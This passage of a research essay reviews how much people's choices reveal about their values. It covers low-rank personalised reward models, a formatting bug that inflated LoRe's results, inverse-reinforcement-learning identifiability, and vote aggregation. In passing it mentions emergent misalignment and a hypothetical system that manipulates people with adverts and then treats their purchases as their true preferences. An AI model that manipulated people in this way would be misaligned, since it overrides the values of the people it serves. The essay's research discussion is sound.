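*LoRe*'s main test used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on responses from 21 language models. The researchers learned the directions from 643 people and tested them on another 643, who each supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. *LoRe* reported predicting 71.0% of the second group's other choices, against 61.0% for a single reward function fitted to everyone. The advantage was smaller among 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, at 66.5% against 63.7%. The method also did well on simulated users, but each was created by mixing ten existing reward models, so the simulated preferences could have at most ten dimensions.

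A ten-point gain from four choices would be remarkable, since four choices between two options carry at most four bits of information, and a bug seems to have contributed to it. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets, quotation marks and commas, so the learner could identify the rejected response from its formatting alone. Fixing the bug lowered the code's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. The published accuracy was 71.0%, so the runs must have differed in other ways too, but Eldagla and colleagues say that LoRe's developers privately attributed the discrepancy to this bug.

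The bug also made all the directions converge on the one that detected the formatting. Anyone who counted the model's dimensions would have found only one, and might have mistaken that result for a finding about human preferences.

### Principal components of what?

Zarncke's evidence that a few dimensions capture most of the variation in preferences comes partly from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They pooled 550,000 pairs of responses, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each pair, they subtracted the coordinates of the rejected response from those of the chosen one, then ran principal component analysis on the differences. They treated every resulting direction as a possible reward function, 2,048 for one model and 4,096 for another.

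The leading direction performed best overall. In the smaller model, it picked the better response 73.5% of the time on a standard benchmark, about as often as a reward function trained on the same data (73.3%). Other directions were better at particular tasks. The tenth picked the more humorous response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained reward function. Zarncke points out that most of the good directions were among the first 40. Using more than 100 brought no further improvement.

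These results are weaker evidence about people than they seem, because the components mostly describe how chatbot responses differ from one another, whichever ones people like. Reversing a user's choice would change only the sign of the difference between the two responses, and principal component analysis ignores signs. People's choices therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts beforehand. The first component may predict preferences well because the coordinates came from models that developers had already trained to predict preferences.

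Luo and colleagues also tested how well the method adapts to new users, with qualities such as humour and scientific rigour standing in for the users. After seeing five examples of a quality, the smaller model was right 90.0% of the time with 100 principal components and 84.8% with 100 random directions. The trained reward function, which doesn't adapt, was right 71.4% of the time. Random directions therefore gave nearly three quarters of the improvement that principal components gave. With the larger model, random directions helped much less, and one way of generating them did worse than not adapting.

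The same experiments show that an elbow can be an unreliable guide to the number of dimensions. On the standard benchmark, performance levelled off after about 15 comparisons, although the learner was using 100 directions. Zarncke's formulas would put the elbow for 100 dimensions between 460 and 10,000 comparisons. It came earlier because the learner used a simple rule, giving more weight to directions that had predicted the few available examples well, instead of estimating 100 independent weights. A curve can therefore flatten just because the learner's method can't improve any further.

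### One direction for everybody

Eldagla and colleagues call their way of splitting users' weights into a common and a personal part Reward Basis Decomposition. For user u, the weights are:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share the same w̄, and δ_u is how far user u departs from it. The weights can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes even with a single direction. LoRe's positive weights don't allow this. Penalties on large weights help prevent overfitting.

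The researchers applied the method to data from 1,029 PRISM users and from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by about 15,000 people in five countries. They kept only English conversations from Community Alignment and people with at least 50 usable comparisons, then sampled 200 of these people. Half of the sample had made at least 225 comparisons, over ten times as many as a typical PRISM user. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 directions, five times each.

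On Community Alignment, the existing reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%, whether it used one direction or twenty. The corrected version of LoRe predicted about 61%, worse than the model it started from, because it had almost memorised its training data, on which it was 99.5% accurate.

Keeping the personal parts of the weights instead of deleting them changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. This also held without the penalty on personal weights and, separately, among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

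The researchers also tried 60 newcomers from Community Alignment, which comes close to the test that Zarncke proposed.

| Comparisons from each newcomer | Accuracy with the shared direction alone | Accuracy with personal weights added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five comparisons, the personal weights mostly fitted noise. With more, they did less harm but never helped, so the elbow, if it can be called one, is at zero comparisons. The learner had already learned everything it would about the newcomers' values from other people's choices, but this doesn't mean those values had zero dimensions.

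When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the two directions were almost interchangeable for predicting choices. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own direction predicted 67.2%. The directions, each a list of 4,096 numbers, had a cosine of only 0.37 (identical directions have a cosine of 1, unrelated ones about 0), but the scores they gave to responses had a correlation of 0.92. One would expect this if the directions differed mainly in coordinates that rarely vary between responses, like the weights on tradition and clean water in the town example.

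The agreement did not extend to the other dataset. In a separate set of fits, the direction fitted to Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of the choices in that dataset, while the direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of them, less than the existing reward model's 63.6%. "Shared" here means shared among the users of one dataset when they answer that dataset's questions.

### Would the method have noticed?

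A method that can't detect personal differences would find none even if they existed. To test whether their method could detect them, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who cared about different combinations of ten concepts. All the users judged responses from the same pool, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of the judged pairs. A single direction fitted to everyone was right only 52% of the time, compared with 91% for directions fitted to each user. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

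They also planted a preference in the real PRISM data. They picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and shifted the coordinates so that half the users favoured it and the other half opposed it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

That control shows that 15 comparisons can be enough, but the planted preference was very strong. Even at the weakest strength reported, the shift was half as large as the typical overall difference between two responses. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, responses usually differ along a random direction by only about one sixty-fourth of their overall difference, so the planted signal was about 32 times larger than an ordinary one. The method could have missed weaker preferences. Even among the artificial users, it matched only about half to the right person's values.

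### Why personal weights might add nothing

The simplest explanation is that people mostly agree about which chatbot responses are better. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that personalisation can help only if people disagree with each other and are consistent with themselves. They examined the five people who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts. The five were not unanimous on 49% of the pairs, but each sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are consistent more than 90% of the time. If that is right, a perfect model of each person could beat a perfect model of the majority by at most three to nine percentage points, depending on the person.

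Actual gains on that dataset are small too. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained personalised models that share some of their parameters, which raised accuracy from the previous best of 73.25% to 74.65%. If this gain holds up, it suggests that people's preferences differ in ways a model can learn.

Average accuracy can also hide how poorly a model predicts a minority's preferences. Suppose one user in fifty would choose differently from everyone else in a tenth of all comparisons. A model that learned these differences perfectly would gain only 0.2 percentage points in overall accuracy, about the size of the uncertainty in Eldagla and colleagues' result. But that tenth might include the questions those users care about most.

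Too little data is a more convincing explanation for PRISM than for Community Alignment. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators effectively. But if too few comparisons were the main problem, we would expect some improvement for people who had made 250, and there was none.

The coordinates may leave out what people disagree about, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. They came from a reward model whose developers trained it to give each response one score for everybody, so little in its training favored preserving distinctions on which people differ. When Eldagla and colleagues located eleven concepts among the coordinates, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so a learner using those directions could hardly represent someone who cared about one and not the other. Both controls used artificial preferences built from the coordinates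 themselves. They show that the method can find differences the coordinates contain, but they can't show whether the coordinates contain the real differences between people.

The shared direction predicts only about two thirds of choices. The remaining third could reflect inconsistency, personal values, or things that everyone cares about but the coordinates miss. Repeating some of the questions would help separate these explanations, because how often people give the same answer again would show how predictable their choices could be.

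Preferences can also be described in words. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to list preferences that could explain people's choices between two responses in 33,000 chatbot conversations. This method doesn't rely on one reward model's coordinates, but the number of dimensions depends on how finely the reasons are described. In one example, the paper broadens a preference for a "single-line lambda function" (a very short piece of code) into a preference for conciseness.

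Finally, the sample from Community Alignment left out everyone who didn't write in English and everyone with fewer than 50 comparisons. If people disagree more across languages than within them, this filtering removed much of the disagreement before the analysis began. PRISM covers more countries but has too few choices per person to make up for this. There is some evidence that populations differ. *PRISM-X* (2026), which went back to the original PRISM participants, cites an analysis by Movva and colleagues in which Reddit users preferred informal responses and PRISM participants disliked them. Someone who fitted a model to either group alone could assume that everyone shared that group's attitude to informality, just as the town's analyst did with the weight on liberty. Surveys that ask people directly about their values are a better place to look for such differences.

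The most natural reading of the evidence is that English speakers who answer many questions substantially agree when they choose between chatbot responses. The main reservation is that the coordinates are limited. But people who agree that a clear, helpful answer is better than a muddled one may still disagree about taxes, religion or how to raise children. Even if they agreed completely, their agreement would not show how many weights they share.

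### Directions inside language models

Zarncke also cites *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), which looked for the effect of preference training inside a model. Chaudhury compared the basic version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with the version its developers had trained to be a helpful assistant. He gave both versions 80 pairs of responses that people had compared. He then copied the internal activity of one layer from the trained version into the basic one and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The middle layers had the largest effect. Copying only the four main components of a layer's activity had almost the same effect as copying all of it (161.6 against 160.3 on his measure).

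Zarncke quotes the statement that these four components hold about 15% of the variance, but the paper's own table gives 98.6%. If the table is right, the components contain nearly all the variance in the layer, and we would expect them to reproduce the effect. Either way, the experiment covers one pair of models and 80 comparisons. The two models also differ in much besides values, such as whether they treat a question as something to answer.

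Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from code to other areas, is evidence that models connect different kinds of bad behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how many moral distinctions a model makes, because one direction can change many kinds of behaviour at once while other directions still distinguish them. Even the reader who raised this research under Zarncke's post expected researchers to find further directions for other aspects of goodness.

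In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, covering 49 of the 66, and tested each copy on all 66 in thousands of scenarios where two values conflict. For example, if a model originally acted against honesty in 40% of the relevant scenarios and training it on fairness cut that to 20%, fairness training had closed half of the gap to zero.

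They also used responses that supported or opposed each value to find a direction for it inside the models, much as Cho and colleagues did for morality. The more closely two directions aligned, the more training on one value tended to strengthen the other. The correlation was 0.45, and the maximum possible for this kind of measure was about 0.89. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted this effect, with a correlation of 0.05.

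The pattern of similarities was also much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues call this initial evidence of a value space that models share. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use directions from a language model, but it doesn't establish the number of dimensions. Two models could agree on how similar 66 values are whether those values span three dimensions or sixty. The models may also agree because they learned from similar text. The list contains only values that a company wants its chatbot to have, so it would leave out other things people care about, such as revenge and social status.

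A further analysis sorted 266 values that Claude had expressed in conversations into four clusters, named attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. The number of clusters does not determine the number of dimensions. Towns on a flat map can form dozens of clusters in two dimensions, and the members of a single cluster can differ from one another in hundreds of ways.

### Elephants and goodness

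A reader of Zarncke's post argued that even if a model had exactly one direction for goodness, goodness might be no simpler than elephants, because elephants probably have a direction too. The reader added that counting such directions is the wrong way to predict how many examples a mind needs to learn about either.

The commenter who had cited emergent misalignment largely agreed. He replied that what a model has learned about goodness lies in the connections that the direction activates, and that these take up limited space. A model with eight billion parameters fits into about eight gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That space also has to hold everything else the model has learned, so some decent approximation of goodness must fit into less. He wished there were a way to measure what fraction of a model's parameters deal with a given concept.

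The reply does limit how complex goodness can be, at least as the model represents it, but the limit is far too high to help Zarncke. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits. By the earlier formula for learning a rule of a given length, a learner that had to find a rule that long from moral verdicts alone might need 440 billion verdicts to be right about 90% of new cases. That is over twenty times the number at which Zarncke said we would be doomed.

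A language model learns about goodness from more than labelled verdicts. It learns most of what it knows by predicting human writing, in which people constantly praise, blame and argue with each other. That is why Cho and colleagues could find a morality direction with only 96 short descriptions of actions. The model had already learned the concept, so the descriptions were enough to locate it, though they would have been too few to teach it.

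## What do choices in different circumstances reveal about one set of values?

The town's votes between budgets with equal liberty scores could never reveal Ana's weight on liberty, but a vote on a curfew could. When choices play out over time, people act partly for what they get now and partly for what their actions lead to later. One person's behaviour in one set of circumstances isn't enough to separate these two motives.

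Suppose Ella decides each year whether to live in the town or a nearby village the next year. She discounts next year by 0.9, and she chooses the town 71% of the time, wherever she lives now. Perhaps a year in the town gives her a reward of 1 and a year in the village gives her 0. She can choose again next year, so choosing the town now gains her only one extra year there. That year is worth 0.9 after discounting, and under the logistic formula an advantage of 0.9 gives a 71% probability of choosing the town.

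Or perhaps she doesn't care where she lives, but gains 9 from deciding to move to the town and loses 9 from deciding to leave it. Wherever she wants to go next, she is 9 better off starting from the village. Moving to the town gives her 9 now but leaves her 9 worse off next year, or 8.1 after discounting. The net gain is again 0.9, so she again chooses the town 71% of the time.

| Reward function | Stay in town | Leave town | Stay in village | Move to town |
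|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella likes living in the town | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ella likes arriving in the town | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 |

Cao and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. Let v(s) be the value to a person of everything they expect from situation s onwards. An analyst can choose any numbers at all for v, and exactly one reward function will have those values and produce the observed behaviour:

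r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the chance that the person takes action a in situation s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the situation that follows. The formula assumes that people choose better options more often, with the same amount of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model. Ella's reward function has four numbers, but her behaviour shows only two, her chance of staying in each place, so two remain free. In general, one person's behaviour leaves as many free numbers as there are situations.

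Analysts usually settle the matter by convention. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods tacitly assume that the person is short-sighted, which would turn Ella's 0.9 into an immediate reward for choosing the town. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues point out in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a reward learned in one environment is defined in another only after the analyst chooses such a convention. A standard convention sets the reward for a reference action to zero. If that action is staying put, the convention gives the second row of the table, in which Ella likes arriving.

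Planning with the wrong reward function could hurt Ella. Suppose the council compares permanent tenancies in the town with a scheme that sends tenants back to the village after a year, whatever they decide. If Ella likes living in the town, a permanent tenancy is worth 9 to her when she starts in the village, and the rotating scheme is worth about 4.7. If she likes arriving, the permanent tenancy is still worth 9, but the rotating scheme is worth about 47, because she gains 9 every other year without ever deciding to leave. A planner who wrongly inferred that she likes arriving would therefore choose the rotating scheme, believing it was better for her, and repeatedly move her out of the town she likes living in.

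### Adding a second person

Now suppose that Finn has the same values as Ella but discounts next year by 0.5. If they like living in the town, an extra year there is worth 0.5 to him, and he chooses it 62% of the time. If they like arriving, moving to the town gives him 9 now and takes away only 4.5 next year, so he chooses it 99% of the time. We can therefore tell from Finn's choices whether they like living in the town or arriving there, which we couldn't tell from Ella's.

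The two explanations can also be mixed. Let y be the reward for a year in the town, and let m be the amount they gain by moving there and lose by leaving. The net advantage of choosing the town is γy + (1 − γ)m. Ella's choices imply that 0.9y + 0.1m = 0.9, which many pairs of y and m satisfy. If Finn picks the town 62% of the time, then 0.5y + 0.5m = 0.5. Only y = 1 and m = 0 satisfy both equations.

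Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a test for when two people are enough. For each action a, let T_a be the table of probabilities of getting from each of the n situations to each other one. The two people may face different tables, T¹ and T². The analyst writes the block

[ I − γ₁T¹_a   I − γ₂T²_a ]

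for every action and stacks the blocks on top of one another. (I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) The reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1.

Explaining one person's behaviour leaves n numbers free, so explaining two people's behaviour leaves 2n, but both explanations must give the same reward function. The rank is the number of those 2n numbers that this requirement settles. If it settles all but one, the rewards can still vary only by adding the same amount to all of them, which changes nobody's choices.

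For Ella and Finn, n is 2, so the rank must be 3. Each entry below is the change in an action's reward when the assumed value of a place goes up by one.

| Action | Ella, town | Ella, village | Finn, town | Finn, village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in village | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave town | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Move to town | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Ella's two columns add up to 0.1 in every row and Finn's add up to 0.5, so his total is always five times hers. This is the only linear relation among the four columns, so the rank is 3 and the reward is identifiable. If Finn had the same discount factor as Ella, 0.9, his columns would repeat hers, the rank would fall to 2, and watching him would be the same as watching her for longer.

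Two equally patient people can still be enough if their circumstances differ. If half of Finn's attempts to move fail, for instance, the rank is 3 again even with equal discount factors. Rolland and colleagues also tested 100 randomly generated examples with 18 situations and five actions, and all passed. They add that one person whose circumstances change, perhaps because of a new housing law, could replace the two people if that person's values stay the same.

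The test assumes that the analyst knows how patient each person is and that both people share one reward function. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake a difference in values for a difference in patience.

### What nobody's choices can reveal

Rolland and colleagues proved that when some circumstances change regardless of what anyone does, the reward can't be identified, however many people are observed. Suppose Ella's reward is 5 higher in every dry year. She gets the extra 5 whether she stays or moves, so it affects none of her decisions. The same is true of Finn and everyone else, however patient they are and however the weather varies between them. Their choices therefore can't show how much they like dry weather.

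As with the weight on liberty, this ambiguity is harmless until the options change. In a simulation by Rolland and colleagues, people crossed a grid while the wind pushed them about. Observing more people narrowed down the possible rewards until there were four people, and a fifth added nothing. The reward was still ambiguous, but it was good enough to train the best possible policy for a new pattern of winds. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward that fits the observed people will also work in a new environment if and only if observing someone there would not narrow down the reward further. A machine that could stop the wind would have an option that none of these people had, so their choices might not be enough to guide it.

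Values are easier to identify when they are known to depend on a short list of features. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that decides each year how much to invest, while its productivity rises and falls regardless of its decisions. With 400 situations, identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but two firms facing different amounts of volatility gave a rank of only 552. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two firms were enough to identify all three weights exactly, with no unknown constant.

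This is the best support so far for Zarncke's remark that a bottleneck helps with identifiability. But the researchers took the three features from an economic model of the firm that they had written themselves. Even when the list of features is short, choices can't identify the weight on a feature that no one can control. If Ella cared only about living in the town and dry weather, her choices still couldn't reveal how much weight she gave to dry weather.

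### Nearly identical circumstances

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, which can be misleading when the data are finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which two people pass the test, yet the exact opposite of their true reward fits their choices almost perfectly.

The example has two situations, again called the town and the village. Both people get a reward of 1 for each year in the town and have a discount factor of 0.9, but now a lottery decides where they live. The first person has a 75% chance of living in the village next year, whatever they ask for. The second has a 25% chance, which rises by a small amount β if they are already in the village and ask to stay.

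Suppose a learner concludes that both people lose 1 for each year in the town. The first person's requests have no effect, so that person would choose at random under either reward, and their choices fit the wrong reward as well as the true one. If β is 0.01, the second person asks to stay in the village 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% of the time under its opposite. The rank is 3 for any β above zero, so the learner could find the mistake with unlimited data, but it would need to see nearly 200,000 of these requests to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

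The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where everyone in the village moves to the town the next year but people in the town can choose whether to stay. A machine that maximised the wrong reward would send people back to the village at every opportunity. Over time they would collect a total reward of about 5.0 instead of a possible 9.5.

The analyst would run into a similar problem if Ella's and Finn's patience were too alike. Suppose the analyst thinks Finn's discount factor is 0.5 when it is really 0.54. The analyst then calculates that y is 0.99 and m is 0.09, close to the true values of 1 and 0. If the analyst thinks Finn's discount factor is 0.89 when it is really 0.85, the error is again 0.04, but y comes out as 1.4 and m as −3.6. The analyst would wrongly conclude that Ella and Finn strongly dislike arriving in the town and like living there more than they really do.

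Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank test with an angle. Each environment leaves certain changes in the reward undetected, and θ is the angle between these sets of changes in two environments, ignoring the harmless constant. If both people are nearly optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). In the lottery example, θ shrinks in proportion to β, so making β ten times smaller makes the bound about a hundred times larger. The bound also has other large constants and covers the worst case, so actual losses may be much lower. In a simulated grid where one person faced a north wind and the other an east wind, a stronger wind made the angle larger, and the learned reward worked better under new conditions.

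A learner that can choose which circumstances to observe should therefore look for informative ones. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner estimates what it still doesn't know about the reward before each new demonstration, then picks the environment that would reveal the most. In tests on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown value, this learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that worked through the mazes in turn did after 100.

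It often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block all three goals, a person who would otherwise head for one of them wanders at random, which shows that they don't prefer any square they can reach over another. Someone designing a survey of human values might throw out a question like this because it has no good answer.

In their theory, the bound on the learner's loss after a warm-up period depends on how many dimensions of the reward the available environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are. The bound grows at least with the square of the number of dimensions, so a small k helps here too, although the features must again be known. In an environment outside the available set, the loss has a second part, which comes from directions that none of the available environments cover and which more demonstrations don't reduce.

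### Values and mistakes

So far we have allowed for random errors in people's choices, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases. An analyst sees only the behaviour, and any reward function can fit it if paired with a suitable planner. Ella's choices could mean that she likes the town and is fairly good at getting there, or that she hates it and reliably chooses wrongly.

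Observing choices in more circumstances does not necessarily help, because a planner can make different mistakes in each. Even someone who knew exactly what Ella would do in every possible situation could not work out her values from that alone.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails when simplicity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. They consider three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

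- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the same behaviour for any reward function.
- The person gets 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Each needs only a program for the behaviour plus a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function also produces the behaviour.

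Any sensible explanation of a person's choices also has an opposite that is almost as short and predicts the same choices. The opposite puts a minus sign in front of the reward function and has the planner remove it before choosing. We therefore can't use simplicity alone to tell what someone wants most from what they most want to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A sensible explanation has to include the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But perhaps the shortest program for Ella's behaviour already works by listing her values and her usual mistakes. The sensible explanation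 would then be about as short as the absurd ones, and simplicity couldn't decide between them. Scientists can accept a tie between theories that make the same predictions, but a tie is a problem for a machine that has to act on one of two opposite reward functions.

Their poker example shows how the same ordinary choice can come from opposite motives. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

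Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would settle the question for most of us. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that it would do so only because we already assume a great deal about how people think. These assumptions, which they call normative, concern what counts as a sensible reward or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

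In a follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that a simple normative assumption can single out a reward function even if the function is very complex. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out every opposite explanation, as well as the one in which they want nothing. It doesn't rule out a reward function that gives people 1 for whatever they do. Assuming that rewards depend on a few features of outcomes, such as safety and liberty, would usually rule that out. The bottleneck can therefore serve as a normative assumption as well as reduce the data needed.

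*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest must come from another source. An AI that already understood human concepts might need little additional information to identify the right ones.

The rank test relies on a strong normative assumption, that people differ from perfect choosers only by a known kind of noise. Villin and colleagues find that their guarantee still holds if people choose slightly worse than that, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. For instance, a large literature suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that a day's delay matters much more today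 than a year from now. The calculation for Ella and Finn depended on their constant discount factors. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) was the first study of how much ambiguity remains when people discount in other ways.

People who are still learning reveal even less about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose average performance approaches the best possible over time. In general, an observer can infer only which action that person prefers in each situation. Ella's eventual habits would show that she prefers the town, but not how much she would give up to live there.

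One could also try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning people's biases and rewards in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Choices nobody has made

Some philosophers would say that even a perfect account of what Ella wants now may not tell us what is good for her. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what they would want for their actual self if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. Philosophers call this an ideal-advisor theory. In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

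In his 1989 dispositional theory of value, David Lewis defined valuing something as wanting to want it. An addict who craves a drug and wishes the craving would go away wants the drug but doesn't value it. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining as fully as possible what it would be like.

These theories offer an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann because they count a choice as mistaken if the person's informed self would advise against it. But they also define value by choices nobody has made, in circumstances nobody has been in. No amount of data on what Lonnie buys while ill shows what he would want if he understood his illness.

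Hypothetical questions can fill part of the gap because they can vary things that real options hold fixed. The analyst can ask Ana about a curfew before anyone proposes one, or ask Ella how much rent she would pay for a house where it rarely rains. Hypothetical questions can also separate values from beliefs. If Carla opposes the flood barrier, the analyst can ask whether she would support one that was certain to hold. They can also test for the kind of valuing that Lewis had in mind. A smoker buys cigarettes every day, which looks like a strong and stable preference. If she says she would gladly take a pill to end the craving, the analyst learns something that years of purchases did not show.

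However, the person answering still lacks the relevant knowledge. If someone asks Lonnie what he would want if he knew what was wrong with him, he can't report what his informed self would choose. He may say "milk", which is false, or defer to that self by saying "whatever would make me better", which is true but doesn't tell anyone what to give him.

A researcher can get closer to what fully informed people would want by informing people before asking them. Suppose residents put a weight of 0.20 on clean water at first, 0.30 after one briefing and 0.35 after two. If each further briefing had half the effect of the one before, the weight would approach 0.40. But residents might learn from the third briefing that the town has a second reservoir, and lower the weight to 0.10. Data from partly informed people identify what fully informed people would want only if the researcher assumes something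 about the information they haven't received.

The conclusions people reach about their own values may depend on how they reach them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people assessed their values differently when the order of the questions changed. In other experiments, people who heard an argument about which of two choices was rational sometimes adopted a view that contradicted their earlier one. If the same person would reach different conclusions by reflecting in different orders, "what she would want on reflection" has more than one answer until someone picks an order. It may also be impossible to be fully informed about everything at once, since someone who has lived in many cities can't know what it is like to have known only one village.

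Inferring people's values from their choices is even harder when the machine also informs those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Choices made after persuasion are equally consistent with people having learned what they wanted all along and with the machine having overridden their values. Deciding between these explanations requires another normative assumption, about which kinds of influence count as informing someone.

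Finally, people may have no answer to some questions until someone asks them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) emphasises that people construct their preferences, and disputes the common assumption that preferences adequately represent values. If Ella has never thought about whether she would give up ten years of her life to see her grandchildren grow up in the village, she may decide only as she replies, and a different wording might have led her to the opposite answer. An analyst who recorded her reply as a weight would then be treating a decision she had just made as something that was already true of her.

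## What can pooled choices reveal when people disagree?

Ella and Finn shared one set of values, and the analyst knew which choices were whose. Preference datasets are often less informative because thousands of people each answer a question or two, and the developer pools the answers without recording who gave them. The developer can measure very precisely what share of people choose each option, but when people disagree, that share may not show which option is better for them on average.

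Suppose a town votes on whether to build a clinic or a sports hall, and the result is a tie. Two very different towns could produce this result. In the first, everyone gets the same reward from both options and votes at random. In the second, 31.6% of residents get 10 more units of reward from the clinic, and the other 68.4% get 1 more from the hall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the clinic's supporters vote for it almost every time, and the hall's supporters vote for the clinic 26.9% of the time. The clinic's share is therefore 0.316 × 1 + 0.684 × 0.269 = 0.50, as in the first town. Yet residents of the second town would get about 2.5 more units of reward on average from the clinic than from the hall (0.316 × 10 − 0.684 × 1).

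The worse option can even win the vote. If only 30% of residents strongly favour the clinic, it gets 48.8% of the vote and loses, although its average advantage is still 2.3. The vote shares would be the same in a town where everybody prefers the hall by 0.05, and there the hall is the better option.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens. A preference of 1 already gives a 73% chance of choosing the preferred option, so a preference ten times as strong can add only 27 percentage points. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if the chance rose linearly with preference strength, one could estimate average utility by counting votes.

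They also calculated how much average utility can be lost because of the curve. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let β be the number that multiplies differences in utility in the Bradley-Terry formula. If each person makes only one comparison, then for every method there is a population where the best option's average utility is at least (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) times what the method achieves, even with unlimited voters. This factor is about five for β = 10, which allows preferences as strong as those in the lopsided town. This is a worst case, and the loss will be smaller in many real populations.

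Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that, without some information about who answered, nobody can learn how options rank by average reward, and the usual kinds of estimator can't measure how much preferences vary.

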